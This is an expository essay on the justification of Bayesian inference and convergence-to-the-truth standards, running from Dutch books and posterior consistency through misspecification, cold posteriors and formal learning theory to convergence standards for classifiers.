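Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, working separately in the 1920s and 1930s, defended the use of probabilities for beliefs with an argument about bets. Suppose a radiologist believes to degree 0.7 that the miss rate is below 1%, and to degree 0.4 that it is not. If she treats these numbers as fair prices, she will pay $70 for a ticket worth $100 if the rate is below 1%, and $40 for a ticket worth $100 if it isn't. She has then spent $110 on tickets that will pay exactly $100. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and one exists exactly when degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. David Lewis later extended the argument to learning. If someone plans to revise her beliefs by any rule other than Bayes' theorem, a bookmaker who knows the plan can offer her bets before and after the evidence arrives that together lose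 her money whatever happens.

L. J. Savage reached a similar conclusion in 1954 from axioms about preference. For example, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. He proved that people who satisfy his axioms choose as if they were maximising expected utility under some set of subjective probabilities.

Little about X-rays follows from either argument, because coherence keeps beliefs consistent with one another but does not make them accurate. The radiologist would be coherent if she changed her degrees of belief to 0.7 and 0.3, or to 0.01 and 0.99. Even Wolpert's equal weighting of all labellings, which rules out learning, is a coherent prior.

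### The best method on average

A second justification does concern accuracy. Suppose nature draws the source at random from the analyst's prior, and the source then generates the data. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* proves that no method then has a lower expected log-loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label that occurs) than posterior prediction. Let P̂ be the posterior prediction for the next label and Q any other prediction from the same data. Given those data, Q's expected loss exceeds that of P̂ by

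Σ P̂(y) ln(P̂(y)/Q(y)) = KL(P̂‖Q)

where the sum runs over the possible labels. This divergence is never negative, and is zero only if Q and P̂ agree. If the loss is the number of mistakes, the best method is to choose the label with the higher posterior probability.

Bayes' theorem is very useful when the prior records a known frequency. In the earlier example, a regulator received 1,000 classifiers, 990 with a true error of 3% and ten with 2%. Suppose one of them makes 240 errors on 10,000 images. A classifier with a true error of 3% would make so few errors less than once in 5,000 tests, so a significance test rejects that error rate. But the count is only about 16 times as probable at 2% as at 3%, and classifiers with 3% error are 99 times as common. The posterior probability that this classifier has a true error of 2% is therefore 14%. Over many submissions from the same pool, about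 14% of the classifiers with 240 errors would have a true error of 2%.

Usually there is no such pool, and the analyst averages over possible worlds, weighted by her own opinion. An optimist and a pessimist can each prove that their own method is best under their own weights, even if a third method does better than both in the actual world. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) distinguishes Bayesians who believe their priors, and would bet on them, from those who adopt a default prior and trust the data to correct it. Believing the prior is enough to guarantee validity, but users of default priors have to show in some other way that their posteriors are reliable.

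### Does the posterior find the truth?

Bayesians often reply that the prior matters less as data accumulate. The classic support is a theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) states the theorem for i.i.d. data under some mild technical conditions. The posterior is then consistent for every true source outside a set with prior probability zero, meaning that it gives a probability approaching 1 to any neighbourhood of that source.

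That exceptional set can be very large. Suppose hospital A's prior spreads all its probability evenly over miss rates from 0 to 1%. If the true rate is 2%, the posterior will concentrate just below 1%, however many lungs the hospital examines. Doob's theorem still holds, because the prior gave no probability to the rates at which the analysis fails. The exceptions are usually negligible when there are only a few unknown quantities and the prior covers their whole range. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) recommends the theorem as an easy way to show that consistency holds almost everywhere in many models that statisticians use.

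Problems with infinitely many unknowns are harder, because a prior can fail even if it gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. Suppose an analyst wants to know how many X-rays each patient has had, a number with no upper limit. In truth, half the patients have had one, a quarter two, an eighth three, and so on. Her prior gives probability ½ to a single wrong distribution, in which each proportion is three-quarters of the one before, instead of half. It divides the rest among versions of the true distribution that allow at most k X-rays, for different values of k. These versions come as close to the truth as one likes as k grows, but each is ruled out once a patient has had more than k. If the prior probabilities shrink fast enough as k grows, the posterior probability of the wrong distribution tends to 1 as she collects more data.

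David Freedman made such failures famous in 1963. Two years later he showed that they are typical in a topological sense, because the combinations of source and prior for which the posterior is consistent form only a meagre set. Topologists treat such a set as negligible, since it is a countable union of sets, none of which is dense in any region. Many statisticians concluded that Bayesian methods were unfit for problems of this kind. Kleijn thinks they should have concluded that a condition was missing, and that Lorraine Schwartz had already found it.

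Schwartz's 1965 theorem has two conditions. Statistical tests must distinguish the true source from all sources outside a neighbourhood of it, with error probabilities that shrink to zero. The prior must also give positive probability to the set of sources within any given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth, however small. The tests ensure that the combined likelihood of distant sources shrinks exponentially relative to that of the truth. The likelihood of sources very close to the truth shrinks much more slowly, so if the prior gives them any probability, they eventually dominate the posterior. In the X-ray counts example, the second condition fails because every version with a maximum gives probability zero to something that really happens, which makes its divergence from the truth infinite.

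*Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) points out that Schwartz's guarantee, unlike Doob's, covers every source that meets the conditions. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Kleijn gives an example, with data from an interval of known width and unknown position, in which no prior meets the second condition but the posterior is still consistent. He thinks Doob's theorem may be all a Bayesian requires, while a frequentist demands strictly more. Lin credits Freedman with turning that demand into a constraint on priors, under which a prior is acceptable only if it has a high chance of leading to the truth in every world the background assumption allows.

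### Must a Bayesian be certain of success?

A Bayesian who accepts Doob's theorem gives probability zero to the sources on which she would fail, so she must be certain of success. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, objects to this certainty with an example about weather forecasts. Each day a forecaster gives a probability of snow based on all previous days. She is calibrated, in a weak sense, if her forecasts match the frequency of snow in the long run, both on days when she forecasts at least 50% and on days when she forecasts less. A. P. Dawid proved in 1982 that every Bayesian forecaster is certain she will be calibrated, but Belot proves that for each forecaster, the weather sequences on which she is calibrated form a meagre set.

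His proof uses a game in which two players take turns extending the sequence. The second player makes it snow whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. She continues until the average error on one of the two groups of days is at least 25 percentage points, then ends her turn. Errors of this size therefore recur forever, whatever the first player does. By a known theorem, a set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy for keeping the final sequence out of it.

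Belot concludes that Bayesian rationality requires people to be certain of success at a task where success is rare among the possibilities. "Rare" here means topologically small, or meagre, and in this sense the objection applies equally to frequentists who assume i.i.d. data. The sequences in which the frequency of snow converges to any limit at all also form a meagre set, yet anyone who assumes independent draws from a stable source is certain, by the law of large numbers, that the frequency will converge. Frequentists do have the advantage of treating the stable source as an assumption that could be false, whereas someone whose prior covers only stable sources has given it probability 1. Adam Elga's *Bayesian Humility* (2016) replies to an earlier version of Belot's objection. It argues that the convergence theorems rely on countable additivity, the rule that probabilities of infinitely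 many exclusive events add up. A Bayesian who gives up this rule can doubt her own success.

### When every candidate is wrong

Suppose now that the prior leaves out the true source, which is what statisticians call misspecification. Let d(θ) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of candidate θ from the truth, and d* its smallest value among the candidates. According to *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, under fairly mild conditions

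posterior(θ) ≈ prior(θ) × exp(−n(d(θ) − d*))

after n observations, up to rescaling. The posterior therefore concentrates on the candidates nearest to the truth, as it did at 1% for the hospital that had excluded higher miss rates.

If two candidates are equally near the truth, the posterior may never settle on either. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives the example of a fair coin and an analyst who considers only two biased ones. If the biased coins have a 60% and a 40% chance of heads, each toss moves the logarithm of the odds between them up or down by 0.41, at random. After 10,000 tosses, there is a 91% chance that the analyst is more than 99% sure of one of the two, even though both are wrong. If the tosses continue forever, her opinion will reverse infinitely often.

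Even a unique nearest candidate may not help. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford constructed a problem in which a good classifier has substantial prior probability, but the Bayesian analysis rejects it at every large sample size. The analyst turns each classifier in an infinite list into a probability model in a standard way, by assuming that its error rate is the same for every input.

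Suppose the good classifier has a true error of 20% and all the others have 30%, because they are right on the easy 40% of cases and no better than chance on the rest. In a sample of 1,000 cases, about 600 are hard, and roughly one bad classifier in 2⁶⁰⁰ gets them all right by luck. The list of classifiers is infinite, so it contains such a classifier, and if the prior declines slowly along the list, that classifier's prior probability is not much below 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. The good classifier makes about 200 mistakes, so the labels have a probability of at most about 2⁻⁷²² under its model. The lucky classifier's posterior probability is therefore roughly 2¹⁰⁰ times the good classifier's. Predictions that average over the whole posterior also fail if the set-up is changed slightly.

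The Bayesian error can reach 36% when the best classifier errs on 20% of cases, and 7% when the best errs on 2%. The cause is the false assumption about noise, not the prior. If the good classifier's probability model had been exactly right, a standard theorem would have guaranteed that the posterior concentrated on it. Grünwald and Langford also prove that an analyst who uses the same prior as weights in the bound for individual models, and picks the classifier with the lowest bound, will approach the best classifier's error rate. If the good classifier has prior weight ½ here, its bound is about 0.26 and the lucky one's is about 0.47.

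Grünwald and Langford respond to the objection that Bayesian inference was not designed for false models by noting that people use it with such models all the time. They acknowledge that the failure requires a class of infinite VC dimension, and that the proof does not cover classifiers with numerical outputs, to which analysts have mostly applied this way of building probability models.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a similar problem in ordinary regression. In their simulations, only four of 50 features affected the outcome. About half the data points were exactly zero in every feature and in the outcome, and the rest were noisy, but the analysis assumed equal noise everywhere. The posterior moved towards models with more and more features, and its predictions were poor and overconfident, even though the zero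 points lie exactly on the correct line. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 candidate features instead of 50. When the noise really was equal, the same analysis worked very well.

Grünwald and van Ommen admit that these data were "evilly chosen", and they leave open how often real data cause the same problem. Some forms of cross-validation also did badly in their tests, so the problem is not confined to Bayesian methods.

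### Giving the data less weight

Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, usually between 0 and 1:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)^η

This is called a tempered posterior. With η = 0.5, 300 collapsed lungs count as 150, and the uniform prior's upper bound on the miss rate rises from 0.99% to 1.96%. SafeBayes chooses η by predicting each case from the earlier ones with several values of η and keeping the value with the lowest total loss. The loss penalises a posterior that is still divided among conflicting models. In the simulations, SafeBayes did far better than the standard posterior when the noise assumption was false, and only slightly worse when it was true.

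For a long time there was little theory about powers chosen from the data. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) gives conditions under which the posterior mean and other moments are consistent and the mean is approximately normal in large samples, even if the power depends arbitrarily on the data.

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, show that in moderate to large samples the choice of power has no meaningful effect on predictions. This is compatible with the regression experiment, because their result concerns samples large enough for the posterior to have concentrated, and Grünwald and van Ommen's failure occurs before it has. Tempering is therefore most useful at sample sizes where the analyst has least evidence for choosing the power. It also can't supply a missing candidate.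 In the fair-coin example, any fixed positive power would only shrink the swings between the two wrong answers.

### A prior for every computable world

One way to reduce the risk that a prior leaves out the truth is to leave out as little as possible. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every source a computer program could simulate. The prior probability of a sequence is the chance that a universal computer, given random bits as its program, produces output that begins with that sequence. A source with a b-bit program therefore gets a weight of at least about 2⁻ᵇ.

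A mixture that gives weight w to the true source gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the source gives it. The mixture's expected total log-loss, over any number of predictions, therefore exceeds the true source's by at most ln(1/w). For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total excess is at most about 693 nats, so the average excess per prediction tends to zero. Unlike the average-case theorem, this guarantee holds in each world that the prior covers.

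*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) argues against writers who take the success of Solomonoff's prior as a justification of Occam's razor. The prior gives more weight to sources with shorter programs. But once the method is written as an ordinary Bayesian mixture, its guarantee follows from the true source having positive weight, and any mixture with positive weights has a guarantee of this kind. Solomonoff's method differs from other mixtures in assuming that the world is computable in the required sense. On Sterkenburg's analysis, the supposed preference for simplicity is really this assumption, so the guarantee cannot justify a preference for simplicity in general.

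No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that computable approximations to it lose the guarantee of convergence. Hilary Putnam had already shown that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable hypothesis. Given any computable method of prediction, one can write a program that runs the method and always outputs the opposite of what it predicts, much like the hostile weather in Belot's game. The paper concludes that people can expect convergence only if they share substantive assumptions about the world that go beyond computability. A subjective Bayesian can accept this, but it is a serious difficulty for anyone who hoped for a neutral prior.

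### Neural networks and cold posteriors

For neural networks, the usual prior treats the weights as independent draws from a normal distribution. Engineers choose it mainly for convenience, since nobody has prior beliefs about individual weights. They then average predictions over the posterior, in practice using either a sample of weight settings or an approximation to the posterior around one good setting.

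In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues reported the "cold posterior effect": such networks often predict better if one raises the whole posterior to the power 1/T, with a "temperature" T below 1. This gives the data more weight, whereas SafeBayes gives them less. At T = 0.5, 300 collapsed lungs count as 600, and the uniform prior's upper bound on the miss rate drops to 0.5%. If the prior and likelihood were right and the calculation exact, T = 1 would be best on average, so at least one of those conditions did not hold.

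Part of the problem comes from approximating the posterior. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) compared several approximations on a set of film reviews. The effect was strong with a normal approximation and very mild with methods that sample from the posterior more accurately.

Laurence Aitchison suggested in 2020 that the likelihood is also wrong, because people curate the training data. If a picture enters a collection only when three people independently agree on its label, that label provides as much evidence as three ordinary labels, so a likelihood that counts it once gives it too little weight. A low temperature would then roughly correct for this curation.

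*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) adds that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the standard posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data less closely than it should. It also shows that a cold posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different prior and likelihood, so it does not conflict with Bayes' theorem. However, this means that an engineer who adjusts T is changing her prior and likelihood until the predictions improve. Her best reason to trust the final network is then its performance on held-out data. *Priors Matter* (2025) found the same benefit from low temperatures in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the results of its own actions.

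### Trusting a model because it has passed checks

Gelman and Shalizi think that good Bayesian work involves revising models when they fail, and that the standard philosophy of Bayesian inference describes this practice badly. On the standard view, the prior represents what the analyst believes and the posterior gives the updated probability of each hypothesis. But statisticians rarely believe that any of their models is exactly true, so a prior that matched their beliefs would give the whole set zero probability. Gelman and Shalizi instead treat the prior as one more assumption, which stabilises the estimates much as a complexity penalty does and which the data can discredit.

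Their main tool is the posterior predictive check. The analyst draws parameter values from the posterior, uses them to simulate datasets of the same size as the real one, and looks for differences between the simulated and real data. Suppose again that hospital A's test images came from 2,000 patients with five images each, and that the 200 errors all fell on 40 patients. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 2%, they would fall on about 192 patients, give or take 13, so practically no simulated dataset would look like the real one. The hospital should therefore drop the assumption of independence. It could not have discovered the problem from the original posterior alone, because every candidate compared there shared that assumption.

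Gelman used such checks in a study of income and voting in American states. The first model gave income the same effect everywhere. Graphs showed that it did not fit, so he and his colleagues let the effect vary by state, without ever calculating the probability that a model was true. They then found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

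A strict subjectivist objects to rejecting a model when there is no alternative to compare it with. Any large dataset is extremely improbable under every model, so improbability alone cannot count against one of them. Mark Schervish writes in a textbook, quoted by Gelman and Shalizi, that such tests "have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". The subjectivist can still explain why the 40 patients are alarming. Everyone who sees them immediately thinks of a rival model in which errors cluster by patient, and the data are vastly more probable under that model. John Kruschke argued similarly in a 2013 reply to Gelman and Shalizi. He agreed that analysts need checks to escape from their initial set of models, but held that a check should lead to a Bayesian analysis of an expanded model that includes the alternative.

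Reserving some prior probability for "none of the above" does not save the standard view, because that hypothesis gives the data no definite probability, so Bayes' theorem cannot update it. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if one could calculate such a probability, including it would generally change the posterior substantially. The dispute makes little difference for the clustered errors, since both sides would fit the model with clusters next. They disagree about whether the hospital had reason to distrust the old model before anyone had thought of a better one.

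## What is the Peircean standard of convergence to the truth?

Gelman and Shalizi trust a model provisionally, because their checks can expose its faults. C. S. Peirce defended induction itself in a similar way about a century earlier. He imagined a Greek who has seen the tide rise often enough to suspect that it will rise every half-day forever. The Greek tests this idea with further observations, finds his predictions correct, and provisionally accepts it. His observations do not prove it, and Peirce thought his only justification was that his method must eventually correct its own errors.

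As Lin reads Peirce, the Greek needs a method that is guaranteed to work in every world his background assumption leaves open, not one that works in the actual world by luck. The Greek can then judge the method himself without knowing which of those worlds he lives in. Lin rejects the common view that Peirce defined truth as whatever inquiry ends up with, a definition that would make convergence to the truth trivial.

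### From the tides to formal learning theory

In the 1930s, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach used a similar argument to defend the straight rule, which estimates how often something happens in the long run by how often it has happened so far. If a coin has landed heads 520 times in 1,000 tosses, the estimate is 52%. Each estimate is just the share of heads so far, so if that share approaches a limit as the tosses continue, the estimates approach it too. If there is no limit, no rule could converge to one.

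*Means-Ends Epistemology* (Schulte, 2001) describes how Reichenbach's student Hilary Putnam extended the argument to any method guaranteed to settle on the right answer. In 1963 Putnam turned it against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, arguing that other methods would detect patterns in a wider range of possible worlds. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied learners who receive the sentences of an unknown language one at a time and have to settle on a correct grammar. He called this kind of success identification in the limit. Kevin Kelly's 1996 book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* developed these ideas into formal learning theory, a general account of which questions people can answer in this way. As William James put it, "no bell tolls" when science finds the right answer, so the learner may never know that she has succeeded.

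### The raven problem

Suppose a birdwatcher wants to know whether all ravens are black. She examines ravens one at a time, and after each one she answers "yes" or "no" or suspends judgement. The possible evidence forms a tree that forks at every raven, with one branch for a black bird and one for a bird of another colour. A possible world consists of an endless path through this tree, which shows what she would see if she carried on indefinitely, and the answer that is true in that world. She assumes from the outset that either all ravens are black or she would eventually see one that is not. "Yes" is therefore true on the path with only black ravens, and "no" is true on every other path.

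A method achieves uniform convergence to the truth if there is a single number n such that, in every world, its answers are true from the nth raven onwards. No method can achieve this for the question of whether all ravens are black. Suppose n were 1,000. After 1,000 black ravens, the method would have to answer "yes" in a world where all ravens are black and "no" in a world where the next one is white, but it has seen the same birds in both worlds and can't tell them apart. The same argument works for any other n. Uniform convergence in statistical learning theory is a different notion, which concerns the training errors of a class of models.

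Pointwise convergence to the truth requires only that in every world there is some number of observations after which the method always gives the correct answer. That number may differ from world to world. Ordinary induction meets this standard on the question of whether all ravens are black by answering "yes" until a nonblack raven appears and "no" ever after. If all ravens are black, its answer is correct from the start. If the 5,000th raven observed is the first white one, its answer is correct from that observation on.

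A sceptic who suspends judgement until she sees a nonblack raven does not achieve pointwise convergence, because if all ravens are black, she never answers the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) stresses that this argument does not imply that she is irrational or assume that nature is uniform. The argument allows for the next raven being white, however many black ones she has seen.

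### Carnap's objection and the reply

Pointwise convergence allows a method to give bad answers for any finite time at the start. A birdwatcher could answer "no" after each of the first million black ravens, then switch to ordinary induction, and she would still converge in every world. Carnap raised this objection against Reichenbach in 1945. People want to know what to infer now, and a long-run standard gives them no guidance on that.

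Convergentists reply by raising the standard. A method is stable if it never gives up the true answer after giving it. Lin proves that any method for the raven problem that is both stable and pointwise convergent avoids counterinduction, which here means answering "no" when every raven so far has been black. Suppose the birdwatcher answers "no" after ten black ravens. If the ravens go on being black, she must eventually switch to "yes" to converge, say after the twentieth. But the 21st could be white. In that world "no" was true all along, and she gave it up after twenty ravens. The same can happen after a counterinductive answer at any other stage. Ordinary induction is stable because it abandons "yes" only when the evidence has refuted it.

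Lin compares this with a woman at a party who may drink or drive, but not both, so if she must drive, she must not drink. Stability similarly ties an inquirer's answer today to her later ones, so a requirement on the later answers restricts what she can say today. Freedman's requirement that a Bayesian's prior lead to the truth works the same way, with Bayes' theorem linking the prior to later beliefs.

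The reply gives the birdwatcher a reason not to answer "no", but it does not show that "yes" is probably true, and it gives her no odds for a bet on the next raven. It also lets her suspend judgement for the first million birds. She could keep answering "yes" for ten more birds after seeing a white one, because stability only requires her to keep answers that are true.

Schulte closes these gaps by also requiring speed. A convergent method is too slow if another one would settle on the truth at least as early in every world and earlier in some. He considers whether a so far undetected particle exists, a question with the same structure as the raven problem, and proves that only one convergent method is fast enough and also minimises the maximum number of retractions. That method is to answer "no" until an experiment detects the particle, which corresponds to ordinary induction about ravens.

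### How far the reply depends on the choice of standards

The reply to Carnap needs some reason to value stability. Lin appeals to Plato's *Meno*, which holds that true opinions are worth little until they are secured, because people otherwise lose them. Schulte cites Thomas Kuhn, who points out that scientists need a lot of retraining and new equipment when they change their theories. In *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, Lin (2022) calls the choice and ranking of standards the "moving parts" of the theory and accepts that its supporters may disagree about them.

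Replacing stability with speed would allow counterinduction again. Suppose a birdwatcher answers "no" after the first black raven and uses ordinary induction from the second onwards. If the second raven is white, she has had the true answer since the first, one bird earlier than someone who used ordinary induction throughout. Her method is slower in some other worlds, but it passes Schulte's test of speed because no convergent method is at least as fast in every world and faster in some.

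Schulte compares methods by the largest number of retractions each could require, rather than world by world, as people do for speed. In a world-by-world comparison, people can always avoid a possible retraction by waiting for one more raven before answering, and if they always reason this way they never answer.

The predictions that stability supports can also depend on how the question is posed. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction. In one version, either all emeralds are green, or they are green up to some point in the sequence and blue after that. Each possible turning point is a separate hypothesis. Suppose a jeweller sees one green emerald and predicts that the colour will change at the third. If the third is green, she switches to "all green". If a later one is blue, she switches to the hypothesis with the correct turning point.

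The jeweller's method is stable because she always converges and never gives up a true answer, even though she began by predicting blue from a green emerald. If the question had been only whether all emeralds are green, her first answer would have amounted to "no", and the argument about ravens would have ruled it out. Minimising the maximum number of changes of mind does rule out her prediction, because she may need two, whereas someone who answers "all green" until a blue emerald appears needs at most one. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) bases a theory of justified belief on this stricter standard. In that theory, people have different tolerances for changing their minds, and a person has inductive reason to believe something only if she can settle the question within her tolerance, with as few changes as possible.

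For some questions, neither standard helps. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. No finite number of swans can refute either hypothesis, since any exceptions so far might be the only ones. An observer can still converge by switching only when more than 70% of the swans she has seen are of the other colour. But no convergent method for this question can be stable. If the observer sees white swans until she answers "white", as she eventually must, then black swans until she answers "black", and then white swans forever, she has given up an answer that was true all along. Repeating this alternation before the colour settles can force any number of changes of mind. Carnap's objection therefore still stands for the swans, unless someone finds another standard that is achievable and restricts the early answers.

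According to formal learning theory, some method can identify the true hypothesis in the limit if and only if each hypothesis is equivalent to a finite or countable list of alternatives, each of which the evidence would eventually refute if it were false. "All but finitely many swans are white" meets this condition because it means that at most one swan is black, or at most two, and so on.

The question about ravens would fail this test without the birdwatcher's background assumption, because a white raven could then always stay out of her sight. She would see only black ravens, just as she would if all ravens were black, so a method that converges to the truth in one of these worlds must fail in the other. Lin calls this the hard raven problem and looks for the best achievable standard. He proposes convergence in almost every world, which allows a method to fail in a set of worlds only if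 any finite run of evidence could continue in a way that rules them all out. He applies this condition separately to the worlds where "yes" is true and the worlds where "no" is true.

Ordinary induction fails in the world with the hidden white raven, but that world is a negligible exception among the "no" worlds, because a white raven could turn up after any run of black ones. A birdwatcher who always answers "no" fails in every world where "yes" is true. Lin's full standard also requires that a method be stable and that no other method converge in all the same worlds and in additional ones. He proves that only methods that use induction meet this standard.

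This result depends heavily on treating the two sets of worlds separately. If we put all the worlds together, those in which the birdwatcher sees only black ravens become negligible whether or not a white one is hiding, and always answering "no" meets the standard as well as induction does. Lin separates the two sets because he wants success almost everywhere whichever answer is true. This is even-handed, but someone who worries about hidden ravens need not accept it. Lin's *A General Theory of (Identification in the) Limit and Convergence* proposes another definition of success for questions that even endless data might not settle.

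### Certainty, chance and approximation

Statistical questions are of this kind. A fair coin could land heads, tails, heads, tails forever, and so could a coin with a 60% chance of heads. Statisticians therefore use weaker standards than formal learning theorists do. In *Unified Inductive Logic*, Lin arranges three standards from highest to lowest:

- Exact truth for certain: in every world, there is a sample size from which point on the method's answer is true.
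- Exact truth with high chance: for every δ > 0 and in every world, there is a sample size from which point on the answer is true with probability above 1 − δ.
- Near truth with high chance: for every ε > 0 and δ > 0 and in every world, there is a sample size from which point on the answer is within ε of the truth with probability above 1 − δ.

Lin's principle is "strive for the highest achievable". An inference method is justified only if it meets the highest standard that any method could meet for the problem at hand. On this view, learning theorists and statisticians follow the same principle and differ only in the difficulty of their problems. Lin also extends the principle to classifiers.

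With the original background assumption, ordinary induction about ravens gives the exact truth for certain. No method can do this when the question is whether a coin is fair, because a fair coin and an unfair one can produce the same endless sequence, and a method must give the same answers to the same data. Lin shows that a method can still reach the exact truth with high chance. After n tosses, his rule answers "fair" if the share of heads is within 1/n^(1/4) of one half. By Bernoulli's law of large numbers, the share differs from the true bias by ε or more with probability at most 1/(4nε²), which becomes 1/(4√n) when ε is 1/n^(1/4). After 10,000 tosses, the rule allows a gap of 10 percentage points, and the chance of calling a fair coin unfair is at most 0.25%.

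If the coin is unfair, the permitted gap eventually becomes smaller than the distance between its chance of heads and one half, and from then on the chance of a wrong answer shrinks to zero. A coin with a 60% chance of heads has about an even chance of being classified as unfair after 10,000 tosses, but one with a 51% chance of heads needs about 100 million. After a million tosses of the second coin, the share of heads will be about 20 standard deviations from one half, and the rule will still almost certainly classify the coin as fair. Lin uses the rule only to prove that the standard is achievable, but this very poor test meets the standard as fully as a good one does.

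Carnap's objection therefore applies to statistics too. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a statistical counterpart of stability that Konstantin Genin studied in 2018. Suppose a trial with 1,000 patients has a 90% chance of correctly showing that a vaccine works, but the same method has only an 80% chance with 1,500 patients. Common statistical tests can get worse with more data like this. Genin showed that in many problems people can keep such drops below a set limit. That makes a true result easier to replicate in a larger trial, though the method may still converge slowly.

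If the question is the coin's exact bias, no method can guarantee even a high chance of giving the exact truth. Every possible sample is a finite string of heads and tails, and one could put all such strings in a numbered list. No numbered list can contain every bias between 0 and 1. A method gives at most one answer per sample, so there are some biases it never gives. If the coin has one of those biases, the method's chance of giving the exact truth is zero at every sample size.

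The observed share of heads does get close to the truth with high probability, again by the law of large numbers. The bound of 1/(4nε²) is the same for every bias, so the guarantee is uniform, which Lin's third standard does not require. Lin mentions uniform versions of all three standards but leaves them out of his ranking.

Both of Lin's standards for chance apply to each sample size separately, so they do not rule out occasional lapses that keep recurring forever. *Peirce's convergence theory of truth redux* (2019) contrasts Bernoulli's law with the strong law of large numbers, which Émile Borel proved in 1909. Under the strong law, the share of heads eventually stays close to the true bias with probability one. *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) sets a similarly demanding standard by requiring tests that a computer can run to give only finitely many wrong answers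 with probability one. It identifies the sets of hypotheses for which such a test exists, and proves that some questions about a distribution's mean have no such test.

Peirce himself studied estimation in 1878, using balls drawn at random, with replacement, from an urn that contains black and white balls in unknown proportion. His standard was to get near the true share of white balls with high probability. But an urn holds a finite number of balls, so the share is a fraction, and we can list all the fractions: 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and so on. The argument from counting therefore doesn't apply, and we can find the exact share with high probability. After n draws, we can choose the first fraction on the list that is within 1/n^(1/4) of the observed share. If a third of the balls are white, 21,000 draws are enough for this rule to give exactly 1/3 with probability above 99%.

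By Lin's principle, then, Peirce set the standard for the urn too low. Yet the observed share can be much more useful than the rule that meets the higher standard. If 45% of the balls are white, the rule will almost certainly still give 1/2 after 50,000 draws, while the observed share will almost certainly be within a percentage point of the truth. A rule that narrowed the permitted gap faster could meet the higher standard and also get close to the truth sooner, but none of Lin's three standards requires faster narrowing.

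## Which convergence standards can a classifier meet?

Coins, urns and ravens pose questions that have true answers. To judge learning algorithms by the same principle, Lin needs such a question about classifiers, and he asks which model in a given hypothesis class predicts best. The possible answers are the models in the class, and the evidence is a growing sequence of labelled cases. The background assumption allows any source, provided that the cases are i.i.d. The loss of a model h is its excess error over the best model in the class H:

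Loss(h) = R(h) − min R(h′)

where the minimum runs over all h′ in H. A learning algorithm converges to the truth if this loss goes to zero. "Truth" means rather little here, since even the best model in a class can be a poor one.

Lin requires that exactly one answer have zero loss in each possible world, and classification violates this. Two models tie if they disagree only on images that never turn up, or only on images that show a collapsed lung exactly half the time. If a coin toss settled every label, all models would have a true error of 50% and tie for best. Lin says he adopts the requirement for simplicity and that it is not hard to relax. The obvious fix is to count every model with zero loss as a true answer. An infinite class may also have no best model, because for every model there is a slightly better one. The loss must then be measured from the limit that the models' errors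 approach.

### What the sample size may depend on

Learning theorists rank guarantees by what one would have to know to say how many cases are enough. Sterkenburg, following a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, compares three guarantees that share one formula. For every source and every model h in the class, a sample of at least m cases must ensure that

P[R(L(S)) ≤ R(h) + ε] ≥ 1 − δ

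PAC learnability requires the sample size m to depend only on ε and δ, so engineers can calculate it before they know anything about the source. Nonuniform learnability also allows m to depend on the model h, so the algorithm may need more data to match some models than others. Consistency allows m to depend on the source as well.

In the terms used for ravens and coins, PAC learnability is a uniform guarantee of getting close to the truth with high probability, and consistency is the pointwise version. Nonuniform learnability falls between the two in strength. A class is nonuniformly learnable exactly when it is a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension, and structural risk minimisation (SRM) can learn every such class.

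### Three kinds of class

Lin proves which of his standards are achievable for ravens and coins, and his proofs can be extended to classifiers. No algorithm is guaranteed to end up with the best model, because sources with different best models can produce the same infinite sequence of data. For the same reason, no method is guaranteed to determine whether a coin is fair. The highest remaining standard is to pick a best model with high probability.

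For a finite class, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) meets this standard. Let Δ be the gap between the lowest true error in the class and the next lowest. If every model's training error is less than Δ/2 from its true error, ERM picks a best model. By the finite-class bound, ERM fails to do so with probability at most 2|H| exp(−mΔ²/2). With 1,000 models and a gap of half a percentage point, about 850,000 images are enough for a 95% chance of success. With a gap a tenth as large, the bound requires about 85 million. The guarantee is only pointwise, because the number of images required depends on Δ, which varies with the source.

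No algorithm can pick a best model uniformly if the class has at least two models. Suppose the source produces only one image, which two of the models label differently. One of them is best if the chance of a collapsed lung is slightly above one half, and the other is best if it is slightly below. For any fixed sample size, the two chances can be so close that the samples have almost the same distribution in both cases. In at least one case, the algorithm therefore picks a best model at most slightly more than half the time.

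However, ERM can come close to the best model uniformly. Getting within half a point of the best takes the same 850,000 images, because the tolerance ε, which the hospital chooses, replaces the unknown Δ in the calculation.

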